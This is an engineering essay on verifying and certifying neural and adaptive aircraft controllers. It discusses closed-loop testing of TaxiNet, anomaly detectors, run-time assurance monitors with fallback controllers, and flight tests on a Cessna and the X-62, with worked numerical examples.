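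Simulated images and artificial weather make it much cheaper to fill such gaps. They can be used in single-image or closed-loop tests, and the choice of test matters more than how realistic the weather looks. A single-image test treats a 2-metre error the same wherever it occurs, but in the loop that error may be harmless in the middle of the runway and dangerous near the edge. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that the size of TaxiNet's errors alone predicted its failures poorly.

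Robustness proofs have a similar limit. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) instead searches for a sequence of small image disturbances that together make the taxiing system fail. The search includes the aircraft's motion, but the disturbances are pixel noise, so it would not produce a shadow or a crossing runway.

A physical adversarial pattern is designed to mislead a network when a camera sees it, such as a sheet laid beside the runway. A photograph can show that the pattern works from one position. To push an aircraft off the runway, the pattern has to keep working as the aircraft approaches and the view changes, so a proper test must let the network steer. The marking that fooled TaxiNet had this effect, though nobody designed it to. The FAA-sponsored report's sample requirement for training data covers only non-adversarial variations,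 so a deliberate pattern would need a separate requirement.

Explanation methods are meant to show what a network responds to, often by colouring the parts of an image that most affect its output. They might reveal that TaxiNet was responding to a side marking or a shadow, which would be a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show whether the aircraft would recover. A coloured map may also mislead, since a network can respond to a region without depending on it for the final answer.

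Changing the suspected cue and rerunning the test gives firmer evidence. Chakraborty and Bansal gradually dimmed the marking in a night-time image and found that the position error shrank as the marking faded. In both TaxiNet studies, the researchers found the failure through closed-loop analysis before they identified the cue. This order seems better, because an engineer who starts with single images has to guess which of many odd responses will matter.

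Runway recordings are also not enough for closed-loop testing, because they show only what the camera saw on the path the aircraft took. If the network would have steered differently, they don't show what the camera would have seen. Engineers can test the network on recordings without feedback, or use artificial images to include feedback, but to test it with both real images and feedback they must let it steer a real aircraft. A pilot with a foot on the brakes can make this reasonably safe at taxiing speed, but has much less time to intervene during a landing.

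## Limits and monitors that act in flight

In run-time assurance, an onboard monitor limits or replaces the output of an adaptive or learned component when a safety condition is about to fail. This works even if the cause of the component's unexpected behavior is unknown, just as a pilot in a taxiing test can brake before the aircraft leaves the runway without knowing why the network is steering it off. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the monitor and whatever takes over from the component.

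*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks. Its best-known success, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-35 fighter, involves no machine learning. The component that nobody can verify is the human pilot, and the system takes over when the pilot is about to hit the ground. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credits it with saving lives and aircraft. Skoog explains in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* that such a system predicts the aircraft's escape paths and the threat ahead, then decides whether it has to evade.

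ASTM F3269, an industry standard for drones, describes the general arrangement. Its long-term aim, according to Cofer's 2020 slides, is to let developers keep changing the complex component without recertifying the whole aircraft.

### Limits on inputs, parameters and outputs

The simplest protection is a fixed limit, like the one on the Space Launch System's adaptive gain.

A limit on the output can reduce the harm from a fault that nobody has found. In the delayed heading loop, a gain of 1.2 produces an oscillation that keeps growing. Suppose the autopilot limits every commanded turn to 1 degree per step. Starting with two readings of 1 degree, the errors now go 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeat. The heading still oscillates, but only by 1 degree either way, which may be tolerable. The limit also slows correction, so an aircraft 30 degrees off course now needs about 30 steps to come back. If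 an aircraft is unstable without feedback, a tight limit could itself cause a loss of control.

An aircraft can slightly exceed a limit even when its commands stay within it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe tests on the X-62, an F-16 modified to test control software, in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They kept the commanded load factor, the force on the pilot as a multiple of gravity, between 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load overshot the limit by a fraction of a g. Their model treated the actuators as a first-order lag, which never overshoots. A second-order response with a damping ratio of 0.7 overshoots by 4.6%, so a step from 1 to 4 g would peak at about 4.14 g. A slightly lower limit on the command would allow for the overshoot.

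Developers can also restrict the inputs. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) suggests rounding the inputs of some simple networks to values from the training data, so that the network never handles a case between training points. This is practical only with a few inputs, for the same reason that large lookup tables are impractical.

### Monitoring the learning

The FAA's 2016 study called for monitors that check in flight whether adaptation is still stable. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues had already built a tool with a related purpose for the neural network on NASA's modified F-15. It treats the network's weights as uncertain and uses their probability distribution to calculate a confidence interval for the network's correction. In a simulated flight, the interval started narrow, widened sharply after a canard failed and the pilot's stick movements exposed the change,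 then narrowed again as the network learned.

As a rough example, if a network with a single weight has been fitted to n measurements of similar size and its typical error is s, the 95% interval for its output is about ±2s/√n. With s = 0.1 and n = 25, the interval is ±0.04. If a failure raises the typical error to 1, the interval widens to ±0.4.

But a narrow interval does not mean that the loop is stable. In Rohrs's counterexample with a constant command r, the error is zero and the output y equals r whenever h = k + 0.5. The control signal h·r − k·y is then 0.5·r for every value of k. A tool that reported only the uncertainty of the output could therefore report a narrow interval while k drifted towards the stability limit of 17.03. It would have to report the uncertainty of each gain as well.

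Rushby suggests a monitor more closely tied to stability. Engineers cannot verify an adaptive loop against a fixed model before flight, because the controller learns part of that model in the air. But they might be able to prove that the conventional part keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation stays small, and that the adaptation stays small if the conventional part behaves well. A monitor could hold the adaptation within the required bound, which moves part of certification to run time. In a desperate emergency, the aircraft could drop the bound and let the controller adapt without limit.

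### Recognising unfamiliar input

Once a network has finished learning, a monitor can check whether the current input resembles the training data. The simplest detector stores a range for each input variable, but this misses unusual combinations. For example, low airspeed and a small angle of attack are each normal, but they seldom occur together in level flight because a slow wing needs a large angle of attack to hold the aircraft up. Better detectors compare the whole input with the training examples, or detect activation patterns in the network that have been associated with poor performance.

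In Cofer's taxiing demonstration, such a detector played a modest role, helping to determine when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing after the system had slowed or stopped it. Separate monitors checked the aircraft's position.

A fault can also change how the aircraft behaves without making any single signal look unusual. Suppose a pilot moves the elevator 5 degrees either way once a second, and the pitch rate varies in step with it by 3 degrees per second either way. A fault then delays the response by a sixth of a second. Each signal still covers the same range in the same pattern, so a detector that examines them separately finds nothing. But software that estimates the elevator's effectiveness by fitting pitch rate to elevator angle now gets 0.3 instead of 0.6, because the two signals are 60 degrees out of phase.

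*Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* tests existing detectors on eight benchmarks built around such changes. The training data contain ordinary anomalies but none of these faults, while the test data contain both. The paper's method, SPIE-AD, repeatedly fits a small set of equations to the sensor data and raises an alarm when the coefficients leave their normal range.

Two of the benchmarks use an F-8 aircraft, two use drones and two use automated insulin delivery, all with synthetic data. The others use real recordings of a blocked drug-delivery tube and of epileptic seizures. A published summary of *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* gives F1 scores for six of the benchmarks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults detected, and a perfect score is 100.

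| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| F8Stuck (aircraft) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| UAVSimG (drone) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| UAVEMA (drone) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| AIDCartridge (insulin) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Medtronic (drug delivery) | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epilepsy | 69.0 | 33.1 |

These scores do not use "point adjustment", a common practice that gives a detector credit for a whole fault if it flags any single moment of it. If a fault lasts 100 samples and the alarm comes on the last one, the adjusted score counts all 100 as caught, even though the aircraft may already have crashed. With this adjustment and with alarm thresholds tuned on the test data, even an untrained method could match the leading detectors.

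The result is a strong warning about detectors that compare distributions, but "no unusual data" should not be taken too literally, because a delay changes the joint pattern of command and response over time, and the best existing method did fairly well on F8Stuck. SPIE-AD also missed some faults, and its scores were lower on the real recordings. The statistical guarantee behind its normal range limits false alarms but does not limit missed faults. In smooth level flight, the data may give it little useful information, a problem it shares with identification-based controllers.

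### A simpler controller in reserve

Detecting trouble is useful only if something safer can take over. Rushby recommends computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted controller flies the aircraft inside a protected region and a certified controller takes over at the edge. A Lyapunov function can define that edge, since the certified controller is known to reduce the function's value.

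The delayed heading loop shows that a monitor can help even if nobody has diagnosed the fault. With the gain at 1.2, the error reaches 1.91 degrees after five steps. Suppose a monitor with its own undelayed sensor switches to a gain of 0.25 whenever the error exceeds 1.5 degrees. The next errors are 1.78, 1.30, 0.86, 0.53 and 0.32 degrees, and the heading settles.

Rushby finds this attractive for an undamaged aircraft. The certified controllers would only have to be safe, so they could use far fewer gain schedules, and the adaptive controller would supply the performance. A damaged aircraft is a harder case because the certified controller may no longer work. The aircraft would then have to stop relying on it at the right moment, and Rushby considers an automatic switchover of that kind "impossible to certify".

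The fallback in Cofer's taxiing system was simply to slow down or stop. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline. One used satellite navigation, another used conventional software to detect the line in camera images, and the third used inertial measurements. The system used the estimate with the highest confidence. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops.

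The monitors also had weaknesses. An inertial monitor estimates position from measured acceleration, so a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes an 18-metre position error after a minute. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can on a taxiway, where the fallback can simply stop the aircraft, but in the air the fallback has to keep it flying.

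### A neural network in a Cessna

Boeing trained a network by reinforcement learning to steer a Cessna Caravan around another aircraft and back to its route. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) report in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* that it succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. When it failed, the aircraft had generally started too close together. They concluded that the network needed a safety layer.

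Connecting the network directly to the aircraft's controller caused oscillations, because the training simulator was simpler than the aircraft and the network's commands were not always smooth. In the final design, the network instead produced a path of waypoints, 20 seconds apart and extending 400 seconds ahead, for the existing controller to follow. This kept a conventional controller between the network and the control surfaces.

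Boeing demonstrated the system in flight in Washington state in 2021, with a second aircraft as the intruder. Cofer's 2023 slides show how the run-time assurance software from Collins Aerospace fitted around it:

1. A receiver picked up the intruder's broadcast position and raised an alert.
2. The network and a conventional backup planner each proposed an avoidance path.
3. The monitor predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan.
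4. It assessed whether the aircraft would stay well clear of each other.
5. A selector passed one of the plans to the flight controls.

The test cases included encounters from several directions, a moving patch of bad weather and a deliberately defective network. In another case, the system made a new plan to extend the period the monitor could assess.

In the abstract of a 2022 talk, Cofer says that run-time assurance was used to "guarantee the absence" of unintended behaviours in this demonstration. That claim is too strong for the network itself, because analysis with the verifier Marabou later showed that Boeing's network did not always turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Cofer labels this as unintended behaviour in slides from 2023. The claim makes more sense if it refers to the whole system, which fits Cofer's view that a network's unexpected behaviour does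 not count if it cannot affect safety.

Even then, the guarantee depends on the prediction. If the intruder flies at 60 metres per second and the monitor's estimate of the intruder's heading is off by 1 degree, the predicted position will be off by about 420 metres at the end of a 400-second plan. The slides don't give the number of encounters or interventions, so the flights show that the arrangement can work but not how reliably.

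### Guardrails on an F-16

In five X-62 flights in September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a monitor that blends commands instead of switching between them. The monitor supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, load factor and position.

The monitor repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. Let h be the smallest safety margin anywhere along the predicted path. The command is

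command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

β sets how close to the limit the backup begins to dominate, and λ is 1 if h falls to zero. If β is 1 per 500 feet, the backup has 5% of the authority with 1,500 feet to spare, 37% with 500 feet, and all of it with none. The theorem behind the method says that the aircraft never leaves the set of states from which the backup works, provided that it behaves like the model.

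The system completed all 14 test points. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly past both limits, and turned the aircraft along the edge of a closed area while the pilot tried to roll towards the area. According to Singletary and colleagues, this was the first use of the theory of control barrier functions on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft. A pilot trying to break the limits is a good substitute for a network that gives unsafe commands, although a network can change its commands much faster.

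Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of related methods on drones for urban use. The safety functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot and assessed risk in real time. Either the software or a pilot could start the emergency response.

### Does a verified monitor make the component acceptable?

Suppose a learned component gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to handle one such command in a million. If the failures are independent, the dangerous outcome occurs once in a billion hours, which meets the usual target for catastrophic failures. Engineers could support the one-in-a-million figure with about 3 million successful simulated interventions.

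But if 1% of the dangerous commands have a cause that also misleads the monitor, the rate is one in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times too high. In the Cessna demonstration, a false position broadcast by the intruder could have misled the planners and the monitor together. The X-15's gain changer was itself a monitor for oscillation, and electrical noise misled it.

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) works out how an argument for a monitored neural controller might satisfy the US military's airworthiness criteria. Under any rules, such an argument needs a safety condition that covers every serious danger. Tests of the X-62 show how easily a danger can be left out. The monitor kept the aircraft within all its set limits, apart from small overshoots in load, yet the aircraft rapidly lost speed in some tests. Singletary and colleagues had left airspeed out of the controlled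 quantities and assumed a zero angle of attack, so their model could not represent a stall. In one test the monitor banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. Holding altitude at that angle takes 3.9 g, which is within the load limit but nearly doubles the speed at which the wing stalls. Limits on pitch and angle of attack would help, as Singletary and colleagues suggest.

Hazard analysis can find some omissions before flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies it to a neural controller for formation flying, with a monitor that checks for collisions and departures from the permitted area. The test plan still requires a safety pilot who can take control at any time.

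The monitor must also act early enough. Suppose two aircraft are flying head-on at 60 metres per second each. One flies straight on. The other must stay at least 1 kilometre away and can turn at up to 3 degrees per second, the limit in the Cessna network's training. By geometry, it has to start turning when they are at least 3.1 kilometres apart, about 26 seconds before they would meet. If detection takes another 10 seconds, the distance becomes 4.3 kilometres. This makes the Boeing network's 2% of failures more worrying than they look, because in most of them the conflict was probably inevitable from the start, so a backup planner could not have prevented it either.

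The fallback must also be able to recover from the aircraft's state when it takes over. The X-62's backup turn assumed an upright aircraft, so it offered no assurance when the aircraft was upside down. This monitor rightly checks the backup from the current state, but it uses a model of a healthy aircraft. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second, and its fallback can pull up at 20 metres per second squared after a half-second lag. It needs 88 metres to level out, so the monitor waits until the aircraft is 88 metres above the floor. If damage has halved the available pull-up, the aircraft needs 150 metres and drops 62 metres below the floor.

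Finally, the intervention must not start an oscillation. When the X-62's pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as authority moved back and forth between pilot and monitor. A simple model suggests why. If the pilot pushes down with constant strength p and the backup pulls up with constant strength b, the two balance when λ = p/(p + b). Near that point, each foot of lost height adds β·p to the upward command. The blend is therefore a feedback loop with a gain of β·p, which doubles if the pilot pushes twice as hard. A smaller β lowers the gain, but the monitor then starts overriding the pilot farther from the floor. Singletary and colleagues accepted the mild oscillation to leave the pilot more control.

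Abrupt switching can be worse. In the heading example, suppose the monitor returns control to the faulty controller as soon as the error falls below 1.5 degrees. The faulty controller pushes the heading off again, the fallback corrects it, and the heading keeps swinging by more than 2 degrees either way, even though both controllers and the monitor meet their specifications. Keeping the fallback in control for the rest of the flight would stop the oscillation, but the aircraft would lose whatever performance the learned component was meant to provide.
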